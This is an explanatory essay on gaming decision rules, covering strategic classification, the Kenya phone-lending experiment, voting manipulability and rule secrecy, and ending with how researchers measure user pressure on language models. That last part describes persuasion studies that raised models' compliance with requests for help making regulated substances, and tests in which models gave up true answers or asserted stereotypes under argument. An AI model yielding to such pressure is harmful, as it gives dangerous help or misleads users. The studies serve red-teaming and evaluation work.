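Hardt and colleagues judge every decision by the person's original data, so their model treats all changes as gaming. But the 25 applicants who climbed to 6 may have done so by paying off debts. If that made them as likely to repay as people who scored 6 from the start, the lender has made no mistakes and has even done some good. The lost accuracy would be zero instead of 25 points, although the scores and approvals would be the same.

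In *Strategic Classification Is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2020), John Miller, Smitha Milli and Moritz Hardt call a change an improvement if it causes a better outcome, such as a higher chance of repayment, and gaming if it affects only the prediction. Past records can't settle which it is. Having books at home might help children learn, or educated parents might both buy books and help with homework. The records could show the same correlation between books and grades in either case, but giving books to families would raise grades only in the first. Miller, Milli and Hardt prove that any reliable method for designing rules that encourage improvement could also be used to solve a nontrivial problem of causal inference. A lender therefore can't avoid the causal question by collecting more data of the same kind.

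The lender could instead run an experiment, offering a randomly chosen half of its applicants a reward for paying off their cards and comparing the two halves' repayments two years later. That would show the average effect of the reward, but not which applicants had reduced their debts and which had only moved them to a relative's card. The lender also couldn't wait two years every time it changed its rule.

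A quicker approach is to use only fields that are known to cause the outcome. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, object to the broader practice of keeping only fields with a theoretical link to the outcome. They say this effectively assumes that people can't manipulate the chosen fields and can manipulate every other field without effort. They argue that people can change most behaviors with some effort, and that a field can carry useful information even if some people game it. A field that affects the outcome may also be easy to fake. For example, income helps people repay loans, but an applicant can invent a salary.

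### Measuring the costs in Kenya

The three researchers estimated these costs in a field experiment, which they describe most fully in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2025), a later version of the same paper. With the Busara Center in Nairobi, they recruited 1,557 smartphone owners and installed an app that recorded more than 1,000 features of how each person used the phone. The app imitated digital lenders, which calculate credit scores from such records. By one estimate, 27% of Kenyan adults had a digital loan at the time. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they paid small weekly rewards instead.

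In some weeks participants could use their phones as they liked, and in others the app paid them for one randomly chosen behavior, for example 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call. The researchers assumed that the cost of changing a behavior rises with the square of the change, so that someone with cost *C* who earns *β* for each extra action will add *β*/*C* actions. They estimated *C* at 0.035 for sending a text and 0.48 for making a call, which means a reward of one cent per action would produce about 29 extra texts a week but only two extra calls.

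The paper's online appendix (2026) gives estimates for dozens of other behaviors. Receiving a call is more than twice as hard as making one, since someone else has to dial. Changing the average length of one's calls is so hard that no realistic reward would have a noticeable effect. People at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change their behavior as those at the 10th.

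The researchers then used these costs to build rules that anticipate gaming. Participants received messages offering up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed, for instance, that they were high earners. The app judged some participants by a standard rule, fitted to ordinary phone use, and others by a "strategy-robust" rule. The standard rule for income rewarded outgoing calls and incoming texts, and penalized outgoing texts. The robust rule dropped incoming texts and cut the penalty on outgoing texts by almost three-quarters, because texts are easy to change.

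Theory also supports giving manipulable data less weight. In *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019), Frankel and Kartik study a designer who deliberately underuses such data. People have less reason to distort data that matter less, so the data become more informative and decisions improve on balance, even though the designer could always do better by using the submitted data more fully.

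The researchers also varied whether participants saw the rule. The table shows the typical error in payments, in US dollars, averaged over all the characteristics that the app tried to guess. (The measure is the root mean squared error, which gives large errors extra weight.)

| | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary phone use, no reward for changing it | 3.66 | 3.74 |
| Reward offered, rule hidden | 3.78 | 3.71 |
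| Reward offered, rule shown | 4.64 | 4.13 |
| The researchers' forecast for a rule that people can see | 7.78 | 4.02 |

Showing people the standard rule raised its error by 23%. Showing them the robust rule raised its error by about 11%, to a level only 9.3% above that of the hidden standard rule (about 8% in the 2020 version of the paper). The standard rule did slightly better on ordinary data, so a lender that tested both rules only on past records would have chosen the one that is easier to game.

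Past data were even more misleading in a simulation by Björkegren and colleagues, who chose the numbers to show how much damage gaming can do. The standard rule had a squared error of 0.25 on the data used to fit it and about 4,200 once people responded. Refitting the rule to the new data reduced the error there to 1.9, but the error rose to about 1,500 when people responded again. The robust rule had errors of about 7 both times.

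The Kenya experiment is the best evidence that researchers can measure gaming costs and use them to build a better rule, but its percentages may not apply elsewhere. Phone use explained only about 3% of the differences in income, so the rules predicted income poorly even without gaming. The same amount of gaming would raise a more accurate rule's error by a larger percentage. Payments were also capped at 1,000 shillings, which limited how much any one person could distort them. For income alone, the robust rule's advantage was too small to distinguish from chance. The forecast in the last row was good for the robust rule but greatly overestimated the damage to the standard one, so the estimated costs were better for ranking the rules than for predicting how badly each would do.

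The experiment almost completely avoided the problem of improvement. Making more calls for a week doesn't give anyone a higher income or a better score on an intelligence test, so nearly every change was gaming. A real lender would not have this advantage, because some habits that raise a credit score, such as saving, also help people repay.

Few lenders will pay for an experiment like this one. The researchers also tried a cheaper method. They asked 171 people, including academics, research staff and online workers, to predict how Kenyans would respond to the rewards. The correlation between the costs implied by these predictions and the measured costs was only 0.30. But in simulations, a rule based on the predictions did much better than the standard rule at predicting income, and about as well at predicting intelligence.

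### How often a lie pays in voting and matching

Economists studied manipulation long before lenders used machine learning, mainly in elections and in systems that assign people to places. Voters and applicants submit a ranking, and manipulation means submitting a false one. In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that if at least three candidates can win and no single voter always decides the result, some voter can sometimes gain by lying about their preferences. A yes-or-no test of manipulability is of little use for comparing voting rules, because nearly all of them fail it.

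Later researchers measured how often voters can benefit from false ballots. One measure is the share of all possible combinations of preferences in which at least one voter could gain from a false ballot. Another is the chance that a random false ballot from a random voter helps that voter. Suppose three voters choose among candidates A, B and C, the candidate with the most first places wins, and A wins ties. A voter can gain only when each candidate has one first place, so that A wins the tie. Someone who likes B best and A least can then vote for C, who wins with two votes. If all rankings are equally likely, some voter can gain from lying in 36 of the 216 combinations, or about 17%. A random ballot from a random voter succeeds only about 2.5% of the time. The same voting rule therefore looks much safer if we assume that voters lie at random than if we assume they know which lie would help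 them.

In 2008 Ehud Friedgut, Gil Kalai and Noam Nisan proved the first quantitative version of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. They showed that in elections with three candidates, if a voting rule treats the candidates alike, random lies succeed with non-negligible probability unless the rule almost always gives the same result as a dictatorship. Elchanan Mossel and Miklós Rácz later extended the result to any larger number of candidates and to rules that favor some of them. They showed that the share of situations open to manipulation can shrink as voters and candidates are added, but no faster than a fixed power of their numbers. These theorems assume that every ranking is equally likely, which is not true of real electorates, so manipulation could be possible more or less often with realistic preferences.

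Parag Pathak and Tayfun Sönmez found a way to compare systems without assuming any probabilities. In 2009 Chicago's school district changed how it assigned places at its selective high schools after about 14,000 applicants had submitted their preferences. Under the old system, each school first considered only the students who had listed it first. A student with high scores who was rejected by a popular first choice could find their second choice already full, so students often did better by listing a safer school first. Under the new system, the district went through students in order of their scores and gave each one the highest school on their list that still had a place. But students could list only four schools, so someone whose four favorites were likely to fill up still had a reason to replace one with a safer choice.

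Both systems were manipulable, but Pathak and Sönmez proved in 2013 that the old one was more so. They call one system more manipulable than another if somebody can gain by lying in every situation where somebody could under the other system, and in at least one more. The same test works for some decision rules. Anyone who can raise their average savings over six months by borrowing from a relative can also raise their savings for a single day, but many people can do it only for a day. A rule that checks a single day is therefore more manipulable than one that checks the six-month average, and a lender can know this without estimating any costs.

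However, the test often can't rank two systems, because each can be manipulated in some situation where the other can't. Even when it can rank them, the ranking doesn't show how many people can gain or how much. A system in which one student in a thousand could gain slightly may rank no better than one in which half of them could gain a great deal.

### What these measures need from the system

All these calculations assume that the rule stays fixed while people respond to it. The lender in the example can work out who will raise their score to 6 because a score of 6 always brings approval. But a language model's answers vary from run to run, and its developer may replace it within months. A tester could replace *f*(*x*) with the probability of approval, but would have to estimate that probability separately for every file.

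The calculations also require a list of everything people can submit. Three candidates allow six possible rankings, and twelve yes-or-no fields allow 4,096 applications. An applicant who can replace any one word of a 100-word letter with any of 10,000 others can produce about a million new letters. In the setting that Ahmadi and colleagues studied, Δ would then be about a million, and the guarantee would be worthless.

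Typing one sentence instead of another takes almost no effort. If every change were effortless, then in the model of Hardt and colleagues, everyone would submit whatever gets approved, and a rule based only on the letter would approve either everyone or no one. In practice, applicants don't know which wording works, and finding it takes time and skill. That effort can suddenly fall when somebody posts a successful letter online, whereas applicants who read a published savings rule still have to find the money.

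Finally, the measures assume that the tester knows what people want. Every loan applicant in the example wants approval, and a voting theorist takes each voter's true ranking as given. People who talk to a language model may have no fixed goal, or may want something other than what they appear to want. Two patients might keep insisting on a diagnosis in the same words, one because they want the model to agree and the other to find out whether the diagnosis holds up when challenged. If the model gives in, the first patient gets what they wanted, but the second is misled.

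## Does publishing a decision rule make it easier to game?

People who know a decision rule can tailor their behavior to it. In the Kenyan phone experiment, showing participants the standard rule raised its error by 23%. Fair Isaac, the company behind a widely used American credit score, keeps its exact formula secret to make the score harder to game. Yet several mathematical models suggest that hiding a rule can leave the decision-maker worse off. The models' results differ mainly because of their different assumptions about what people do when they can't see the rule.

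### The case for secrecy

In the loan example, the lender has to raise the cut-off from 6 to 8.5 if applicants know it, and qualified applicants bear the cost. If nobody knows the cut-off and nobody changes their data, the lender can leave it at 6 and approve the same 40 people, who spend nothing. Keeping the cut-off secret therefore helps honest applicants as well as the lender, as long as it stays secret.

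Secrecy matters most when some of the people affected intend harm. Cofone and Strandburg (2019), in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, quote the legal scholar William Stuntz, who saw "something deeply crazy" in debating police tactics publicly while terrorists listen. Similarly, if a tax authority announced that it audits everyone who deducts more than $10,000, cheats would deduct $9,999, and the rule would catch mainly honest people with large expenses. The discussion site Reddit published its code but withheld the part that protects its voting system from spam programs.

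Publishing a rule also helps some people more than others. Bambauer and Zarsky (2018) point out in *The Algorithm Game* that some groups are less willing or able to game a rule. For example, a published savings rule helps an applicant with a rich relative more than an applicant without one.

### The price of transparency

Akyol, Langbort and Başar (2016), in *Price of Transparency in Strategic Machine Learning*, proposed a measure of what openness costs the decider:

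price of transparency = decider's cost with an open rule ÷ decider's cost with a hidden rule.

A price of 1 means that openness does not raise the cost of the decider's errors, and a price of 2 means that it doubles that cost. One example is a committee that reads professors' letters about job candidates. A professor wants the committee to rate a student somewhat, but not absurdly, higher than the student deserves. If the student's quality is *X* and the professor's bias is *Θ*, the professor would like the committee to act as if the quality were *X* + *Θ*. The committee sorts candidates into classes, such as "invite" and "reject", and assigns the same quality to everyone in a class. Its cost is the average squared difference between a candidate's assigned quality and true quality.

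Suppose that quality and bias both follow bell curves with a variance of 1 and are unrelated. In the model, the professor then does best by reporting *X* + 0.62*Θ*. The committee knows that professors do this but not how biased any one letter is, so it can correct for bias only on average. With two classes, its loss is 0.363 if letters are honest and 0.539 if they are not, so the ratio of the second to the first is about 1.48. With four classes, the losses fall to 0.118 and 0.361, and the ratio rises to about 3.1. The open rule is more accurate with four classes, but the ratio doubles because the loss with honest letters falls even faster. The ratio is therefore a poor way to compare two deciders. It is also undefined in the loan example, where the best hidden rule and the best open rule both make no mistakes.

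Akyol and colleagues assume that everyone reports honestly when the rule is hidden. The decider then has perfect data, so the price of transparency can never fall below 1. Their model therefore can't be used to test whether secrecy could backfire. An experiment can avoid this assumption by measuring gaming both when the rule is hidden and when it is published. In the Kenya experiment, the price for the robust rule was about 1.24, based on squared error, the measure Akyol and colleagues use.

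### When people guess at a hidden rule

People can often learn something about a secret rule from its decisions. In Germany, volunteers gathered data from the public to reverse-engineer the secret SCHUFA credit score. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, study a lender that has built a rule to withstand gaming and then hides it. Applicants see some earlier decisions, estimate the rule from them and change their data to satisfy the estimate. The paper defines a second measure:

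price of opacity = error rate with the rule hidden − error rate with the same rule open.

The loan example shows how a small misjudgment can lead to many wrong decisions. The table gives the number among the 100 applicants.

| What applicants believe | Cut-off of 6 | Cut-off of 8.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The true cut-off | 25 | 0 |
| A cut-off half a point too low | 0 | 25 |
| A cut-off half a point too high | 20 | 5 |
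| Nothing, so they change nothing | 0 | 25 |

When the cut-off is 8.5 and applicants believe it is 8, many qualified people raise their scores only to 8, and the lender refuses them. Only five applicants start between 8 and 8.5, where the belief and the rule disagree, but the lender wrongly refuses 25, so the price of opacity is 25 percentage points. At a cut-off of 6, the same misjudgment removes all 25 mistakes, so the price is minus 25. A lender should therefore choose 6 if it is confident its rule will stay secret, and 8.5 if it publishes the rule.

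Ghalme and colleagues prove that hiding a decision rule increases errors (a positive "price of opacity") whenever secrecy changes the decision for more than twice as many people as the open rule gets wrong. Suppose the open rule is wrong about 5% of people and hiding it changes 15% of decisions. At most 5 of those 15 percentage points can be corrections, so at least 10 are new mistakes. In their model, every changed decision turns an approval into a refusal, so all the new mistakes are refusals of qualified applicants.

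They also simulated gaming with 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, an American site on which people lend to one another. Keeping the rule secret raised the lender's error rate by about 9 percentage points when each applicant had seen few earlier decisions, and still by about 4 points when each had seen 4,096. When applicants had few decisions to learn from, about half of the qualified applicants whom the open rule would have approved could not get a loan. One simulated applicant qualified on her true data, but the lender had refused nearly all of her contacts, so she misread the rule, changed her data and lost the loan. Secrecy can therefore be unfair too, because it favors people who know many successful applicants.

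These results hold only if the lender doesn't foresee how applicants will misread its rule and applicants trust their own estimates. If the lender can predict the misreadings, it can adjust the rule to allow for them. The Kenyan experiment, which tested real people, suggests the opposite, since even the robust rule did worse once people could see it. But participants probably had little chance to work out a hidden rule during a short experiment, whereas borrowers have had decades to study credit scores.

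### When openness makes people improve

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020) find in *Algorithmic Transparency With Strategic Users* that a firm can gain from publishing its decision rule, even under assumptions that favor secrecy. The firm pays a fixed wage and wants to hire only talented people. It can see an applicant's education, which raises productivity, and a second feature that merely correlates with talent, such as wearing glasses. The second feature is very easy to change. While the rule is hidden, applicants don't know which feature to change. Once the firm publishes the rule, they all change the second feature, so it no longer helps the firm identify talent.

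Suppose half of 100 applicants are talented and the wage is 100. A talented worker produces 160, an untalented one produces nothing, and education adds 40 to either's output. Education costs a talented applicant 50 and an untalented one 110. Glasses are worn by 80% of talented applicants and 20% of the others. These invented figures satisfy the model's conditions and give the following results.

| | Rule hidden | Rule open |
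|---|---|---|
| People hired | 40 talented, 10 untalented | 50 talented |
| Output | 6,400 | 10,000 |
| Wages | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Firm's profit | 1,400 | 5,000 |
| Applicants' wages minus education costs | 5,000 | 2,500 |

While the rule is hidden, a talented applicant already has an 80% chance of getting the job, so paying 50 to raise it to 100% isn't worthwhile. Once everyone wears glasses, only education can distinguish talented applicants, and they all pay for it. The firm's profit more than triples, but applicants as a group lose half of what they had gained. Wang and colleagues find that the firm's and applicants' interests often conflict in this way, although both can gain when education is moderately expensive and raises productivity enough.

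The result depends on those costs. If education cost talented applicants more than the wage, nobody would get it, and a firm with an open rule couldn't tell applicants apart. It would hire no one and lose its profit of 1,400. Openness is profitable here because the firm can also use education, which people can't fake and talented people can acquire more cheaply than others can. A lender might use a long record of regular saving similarly, but a lender that relies entirely on easily faked fields has no such feature to use.

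### When the rule keeps changing

A lender could also publish a list of rules and choose one at random for each applicant. Ahmadi and colleagues compare two versions of this policy. In one, applicants know only the probabilities when they decide how to change their data. In the other, the lender draws the rule first and shows it to the applicant. Ahmadi and colleagues prove that showing the rule gives the lender a much better guarantee.

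If the draw is hidden, a lender can be forced to make at least Δ/4 times as many mistakes as the best fixed rule, where Δ is again the number of changes open to an applicant. For the form with twelve yes-or-no fields, that means at least three times as many mistakes. If the draw is open, the lender can keep its extra mistakes growing more slowly than the number of applicants. When the order of applicants is fixed in advance and their number grows a thousandfold, the limit on extra mistakes grows only about a hundredfold.

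The lender does this by occasionally drawing a rule that approves everyone. An applicant who sees that rule has no reason to change anything, so the lender gets honest data and can work out how every other rule would have treated that person. The proof assumes that an adversary who wants the lender to fail picks the applicants, while each applicant only wants approval and responds predictably to the rule. Showing applicants the rule helps because it gives the lender more influence over them without telling the adversary what the draw will be.

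In *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, Shao, Xie and Yang (2025) consider people who know past rules but not the current one, like students who see last year's admission cut-offs. Applicants aim at a weighted average of the past rules, in which each rule counts *γ* times as much as the one that followed it. Suppose a lender has long rewarded savings and switches to rewarding income, and each applicant can improve only one of the two. If *γ* is 0.9, the new rule outweighs the old one after the lender has applied it to seven applicants. If *γ* is 0.99, this takes 69 applicants. Until then, applicants keep improving their savings, and the lender refuses some whom it would have approved if they had known the new rule.

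Shao and colleagues prove that hiding the current rule can multiply the worst-case number of mistakes by about 1/(1 − *γ*), which is 10 when *γ* is 0.9 and 100 when *γ* is 0.99. Secrecy can also leave the lender unsure of people's true data. Someone who knows that no change will help has no reason to alter their data, but someone who is guessing may alter it and still be refused.

Both papers give worst-case guarantees, so they don't show that a typical lender would make ten times as many mistakes by hiding its rule. Shao and colleagues also assume that some available rule would make no mistakes if everyone knew it. In both papers the lender learns after each decision whether the applicant deserved approval, but a real lender never finds out whether someone it refused would have repaid.

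### The legal debate

Bambauer and Zarsky treat secrecy as one of several countermoves against gaming. A decider can also collect more data, make its rule more complex, change the rule often or rely on facts that people can't easily change. Bambauer and Zarsky assess these moves by their effects on autonomy, accuracy, fairness between groups and efficiency, and deliberately don't rank the four values. They observe that American credit, labor and insurance laws often make gaming easier by requiring openness or restricting the use of fixed traits, whereas tax law discourages it by compelling people to disclose the truth.

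Bambauer and Zarsky also argue that gaming can give people some control over how others judge them. Anyone who counts every successful attempt to game a rule as a fault in the rule is therefore valuing accuracy over autonomy.

Cofone and Strandburg accept that gaming can do harm, but argue that governments and companies overstate the danger when they use it as a blanket argument against disclosure. They look at how closely the data track what the decider cares about, how easily people can change the data, and whether the changes lead to wrong decisions. A savings balance on a single day does badly on all three, while a record of paying bills on time does much better because it takes years to build and the effort may make someone a more reliable borrower.

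They therefore want the debate to focus on what to disclose rather than whether to disclose. For example, a lender might publish the fields it uses but keep their exact weights secret. They also warn that secrecy may be cheaper for a company than responding to gaming by finding better data, even when secrecy is worse for society.

Cofone and Strandburg's argument works best when people have to change their behavior because they can't alter the records directly. That is usually true of a credit file, which banks fill in. It is less true of a form on which applicants state their own income, and least true of a letter that a language model reads, because the applicant writes every word. Cofone and Strandburg also say that complex rules are harder to game. This probably holds for an applicant who sees only a description of the rule, but not for an attacker who has a copy of the model and can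 search it by computer.

*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016) looks for ways to hold decision-makers accountable without full disclosure. It accepts that tax authorities and airport security may have to keep part of their selection process secret. The authors' summary, also titled *Accountable Algorithms* (2016), recommends that overseers decide which facts they need to know about a system and make sure that the design lets them check those facts. The most useful facts are invariants, which hold whatever data the system receives. For example, an invariant might be that the text of an applicant's letter never affects the decision.

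A lender can use cryptography to show that it followed a fixed rule without revealing the rule. It first publishes a commitment, a string of characters that fixes the rule but keeps it hidden. Later it can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that a decision followed from the committed rule. This prevents the lender from inventing a rule after the decision, but it doesn't show that the rule is a good one. Kim (2017) argues in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* that technical tools alone can't prevent discriminatory outcomes, because the causes of bias often lie in society and not in the code.

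### Testing against someone who knows the rule

Cryptographers have already settled a similar argument. In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captures a full description of how it works. Only the key, a short secret that users can easily change, has to stay hidden. Claude Shannon later advised designers to assume that "the enemy knows the system". Many people have to know a cipher's design, and replacing it after a leak is slow and expensive, while replacing a key takes moments.

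Kerckhoffs's principle, applied to measurement, means testing a system against someone who knows how it works. If a system scores well only because its workings are secret, the score no longer holds once they leak. A lender should therefore report its decision rule's error both when applicants don't know the rule and when they do, because one former employee could reveal it.

A tester can also estimate how long a hidden rule is likely to stay secret. If a cut-off could be any of 100 values, a broker can find it with at most seven applications by testing the middle of the range and halving the range after each answer. A rule with many fields would take more applications, and a lender can limit how often anyone applies. The number of applications needed to learn the rule is useful to report beside the two error rates.

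The analogy with ciphers fails in one important respect, because a decision rule has no key. A cipher's users can randomly pick a new key that works as well as the old one. A lender's rule is useful because it reflects how income, debts and savings relate to repayment, and the lender can't replace those relationships when people discover them. The lender could vary its cut-off at random, but then it would treat similar applicants differently.

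Random audits are the closest equivalent to a key. A tax authority can publish exactly how it draws returns for audit and keep only this year's draw secret until people have filed. Revealing the draw first, as Ahmadi and colleagues advise, wouldn't work here because people who knew they wouldn't be audited could cheat freely. In their model, the lender reveals the draw to get honest data, but audits deter cheating only if people are unsure whether they will be audited.

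A good cipher stays secure even when its design is public, but a useful decision rule may not. Some fraud checks work only because fraudsters haven't noticed them, and would score close to zero against someone who had. The low score shows that such a check may stop working, but the check can still be useful today. A bank deciding whether to keep it also needs its score against fraudsters who don't know the rule, and some idea of how soon they will find out.

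## How is the effect of user pressure on language models measured?

Testers can't try everything a user might type to a language model, so they pick a few kinds of pressure, apply each one many times and count how often the answer changes. The most common measure is the flip rate, the share of answers that change after the user pushes back. The flip rate depends on the wording of the pressure, the length of the conversation, the choice of questions and how strongly the model favored its original answer.

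### Requests that a model should refuse

The simplest design compares matched requests with and without persuasion. In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash for help making six regulated substances. Half of the requests used one of seven principles of persuasion popularized by the psychologist Robert Cialdini, and the other half were controls. They ran 500 conversations for each combination of model, substance, principle and version (persuasion or control), or 126,000 in total. Persuasion raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%.

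| Principle | Control | With persuasion | Increase in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 25% | 35% | 10 |
| Commitment (an easier request comes first) | 47% | 83% | 36 |
| Liking | 19% | 26% | 7 |
| Reciprocity | 24% | 31% | 7 |
| Scarcity | 54% | 63% | 9 |
| Social proof (others do it too) | 57% | 76% | 19 |
| Unity (shared identity) | 23% | 45% | 22 |

Compliance rose in all 21 combinations of model and principle, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant, so the effect is not limited to one company's models. Its size is harder to interpret. The control requests were all for the same six substances, yet their compliance rates ranged from 19% to 57%, a wider gap than any principle produced. The supposedly neutral parts of a request, such as its setting and format, apparently mattered as much as the persuasion. Meincke and colleagues warn against using the results to rank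 the principles.

Commitment accounts for about a third of the average increase in compliance, but its control does not closely match the persuasion version. In the persuasion version, the conversation already contains a full answer to an easier chemistry question, which might make the model more likely to answer the next question even if commitment plays no role. The other six principles raised compliance by about 12 points on average.

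Meincke and colleagues ran a pilot to select substances for which the models neither always refused nor always complied. This makes a change easier to detect, but the 16-point increase may not hold for requests that models refuse firmly. A language model rated each answer as no, partial or full compliance, and its ratings correlated at about 0.73 with those of two people. The scale reflects how specific an answer is, so an answer can be rated as full compliance even if the procedure wouldn't work.

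*Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the experiment, found a much larger effect. In 28,000 conversations with GPT-4o mini, persuasion raised compliance from 33.3% to 72.0%. The team now describes that study as preliminary. Half of the older experiment consisted of requests to insult the user, which are much milder than requests about drug synthesis, so the two averages don't show how much of the difference comes from the newer models and how much from the different requests.

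### Pressure over many turns

A single request also can't show what happens when a user keeps arguing. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, asked six models 1,236 yes-or-no questions on general knowledge, medical research and hate speech detection, then argued for the wrong answer for up to four turns. After each turn they asked the original question again, but left this check out of the conversation so that it couldn't influence the next turn. They repeated the question because a model may reject an argument in its reply and still give the wrong answer when asked directly.

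Their main measure is

robustness = 100 − percentage of questions answered correctly at first and wrongly by the fourth turn.

GPT-4o mini had the highest average score, 71.7, and the small Llama 3.2 3B, which usually switched at the first turn, had the lowest, 3.5. All six models scored at or near their lowest on the medical questions, averaging 18.0, compared with 43.5 on general knowledge.

The percentage is a share of all questions, including those the model got wrong from the start, so wrong initial answers can raise the score. A model that answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and then abandons half of those answers scores 70 (40 initial errors plus 30 abandoned answers), while a model that answers all 100 correctly and abandons half scores 50. The distortion is probably modest in this experiment because Huang and colleagues kept only questions that GPT-4o answered with at least 95%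 confidence, but it would matter more with harder questions.

Psychologists have found that people who repeatedly express an attitude become harder to persuade, so Huang and colleagues asked the models to rate their confidence from 0 to 5 with every answer. Surprisingly, average resistance fell in 12 of the 18 combinations of model and subject. GPT-4o mini lost 18.7 points on average, although Mistral 7B gained 36.3 points on general knowledge in the basic version of the test. The cause is unknown. Asking for a rating may bring out uncertainty that would otherwise have had no effect, or the extra task may interfere with the first one. Either way, a tester who asks a model how sure it is may change how easily it gives in.

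Instructions have a large effect too. When Huang and colleagues told the models to stick to correct answers despite persuasive arguments, GPT-4o mini's average score rose from 60.1 to 95.0 and Llama 3.3 70B's from 13.1 to 39.2. (These averages cover more conditions than the 71.7 above.) Such a score measures a model together with its instructions, so a company that deploys the model with different instructions needs to test it again.

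GPT-4o wrote the arguments in this experiment without seeing the target's replies, whereas a determined user would read each reply and look for a weak point. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) simulated such a user with Claude Sonnet 5, which could choose among 24 tactics and continue for up to 25 turns. One hundred questions assumed something false, such as that traffic lights detect cars by weight, and another hundred asked for advice that took a stereotype for granted. A target "collapsed" when it asserted the false claim or stereotype as a general truth in its own voice. In the traffic-light conversation, DeepSeek V4 Pro explained the correct mechanism at first and collapsed at turn 12.

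| Share of conversations that ended in collapse | False assumptions, by turn 5 | False assumptions, by turn 25 | Stereotypes, by turn 5 | Stereotypes, by turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

The figures for false assumptions include between 2% and 8% of questions on which the model didn't state the correct position even before any pressure. A five-turn test would have greatly underestimated how often each model gives in. It would still have put these four models in the same order on both sets of questions, so a short test may be enough for choosing between models even when it can't predict how one of them will respond to a stubborn user.

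The simulated user affects the result as much as the number of turns does. By turn 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro had collapsed in 50% of conversations with the adaptive user and 20% with a fixed script. Replacing Claude Sonnet 5 with the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 as the user reduced the collapse rate after 25 turns from 92% to 75%. If a later version of the test uses a stronger model as the user, the same target will probably score worse.

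Tang and colleagues also found that the target's position weakened after 44.3% of emotional appeals, compared with 26.2% of all turns. But the simulated user chose when to appeal to emotion, and it may have done so when the target's position was already weakening. A fair comparison of tactics would assign them at random.

The definition of collapse is so strict that a reply advising a traveler to act as if everyone in a country were a thief still counted as holding firm, because it never asserted the stereotype. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the replies, including its own, though it agreed with a human annotator on 88 of 100 sampled turns. A more basic gap is that every condition contains pressure, so the results don't measure how often a model would drift during a long conversation with a neutral user. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) addresses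 part of this problem by testing a neutral invitation to reconsider separately from sycophantic pressure.

### Tone and accuracy

An insulting or threatening user might make a model agree with a particular error or just answer badly. An, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Vulnerable to Preference-Undermining Attacks (PUA)?*, measured these two effects separately. On about 30,000 multiple-choice questions in English and Chinese, they recorded whether a model chose the correct answer and whether it endorsed a wrong one that the user suggested.

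The same questions were asked with every combination of four tactics: demands for obedience, insults to the model's ability, approval that depends on the answer, and "reality denial", in which the user insists on their own version of the facts. The model's standing instructions told it to put either truth or the user's satisfaction first, which gives 2 × 2⁴ = 32 versions of each question. Testing all of them, a factorial design, lets researchers estimate the effect of each tactic and check whether it depends on the instructions.

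An and colleagues report each tactic's effect as a coefficient on the log-odds of a correct answer, the logarithm of the chance of a correct answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. They code each tactic as −1 when it is off and +1 when it is on, so switching it on changes the log-odds by twice the coefficient. For GPT-5, reality denial has a coefficient of −1.80 on accuracy, so it divides the odds of a correct answer by about 36. A model that was right 90% of the time would then be right about 20% of the time. For the much smaller Qwen3-8B, the coefficient is −0.67, and accuracy would fall from 90% to about 70%. Reality denial had no significant effect on the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

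Other tactics raised accuracy in some models and lowered it in others. Demands for obedience made GPT-5 and the three smaller Qwen3 models less accurate but made Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-Max more accurate. An and colleagues suggest that a firm order may make some models follow the answer format more strictly. They count any reply without a valid option as wrong, so part of the change in measured accuracy may come from changes in formatting.

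The model's instructions could also reverse an effect. According to the coefficients for Gemini 2.5 Pro, reality denial made the model more likely to endorse the user's wrong answer when its instructions put truth first, and less likely when they put pleasing the user first. A test with only one set of instructions would have missed this reversal.

Some of this is probably not manipulation. The reality-denial text is an instruction to answer as if the user's description were correct, which a user may legitimately give, for example when writing fiction. The instruction to please the user comes from the deployer, who is entitled to steer the model. GPT-5's large drop in accuracy could therefore reflect steerability as much as manipulability. The insults are a cleaner test because they contain no instruction that could justify a different answer. Their effects were much smaller, with a coefficient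 of −0.14 for GPT-5's accuracy and coefficients close to zero or slightly positive for the other five models.

### Flip rates and probability margins

All of these designs record whether an answer changed, but not how close it came to changing. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and when testers can see those probabilities they can measure a shift that is too small to alter the answer. De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026), in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, define the margin as

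*S* = log P(true answer) − log P(false answer).

The margin is positive when the model favors the true answer, zero when it favors neither and negative when it favors the false answer. The margin shift, Δ*S*, is the margin under pressure minus the margin without it.

Suppose a model gives the true answer a probability of 0.6 and a particular false answer 0.2, with the rest spread over other words. Its margin is log(0.6/0.2), or 1.10. The user then says they are sure of the false answer, and the probabilities become 0.3 and 0.45. The margin falls to −0.41, and the model switches to the false answer. A second model starts with a margin of 3, so it gives the true answer about 20 times the probability of the false one. The same message lowers its margin to about 1.5, and its answer doesn't change. A third model also starts at 3, but its margin falls further.

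| | Margin before | Margin shift | Margin after | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 1.1 | −1.5 | −0.4 | Flips |
| Second model | 3.0 | −1.5 | 1.5 | Holds |
| Third model | 3.0 | −2.5 | 0.5 | Holds |

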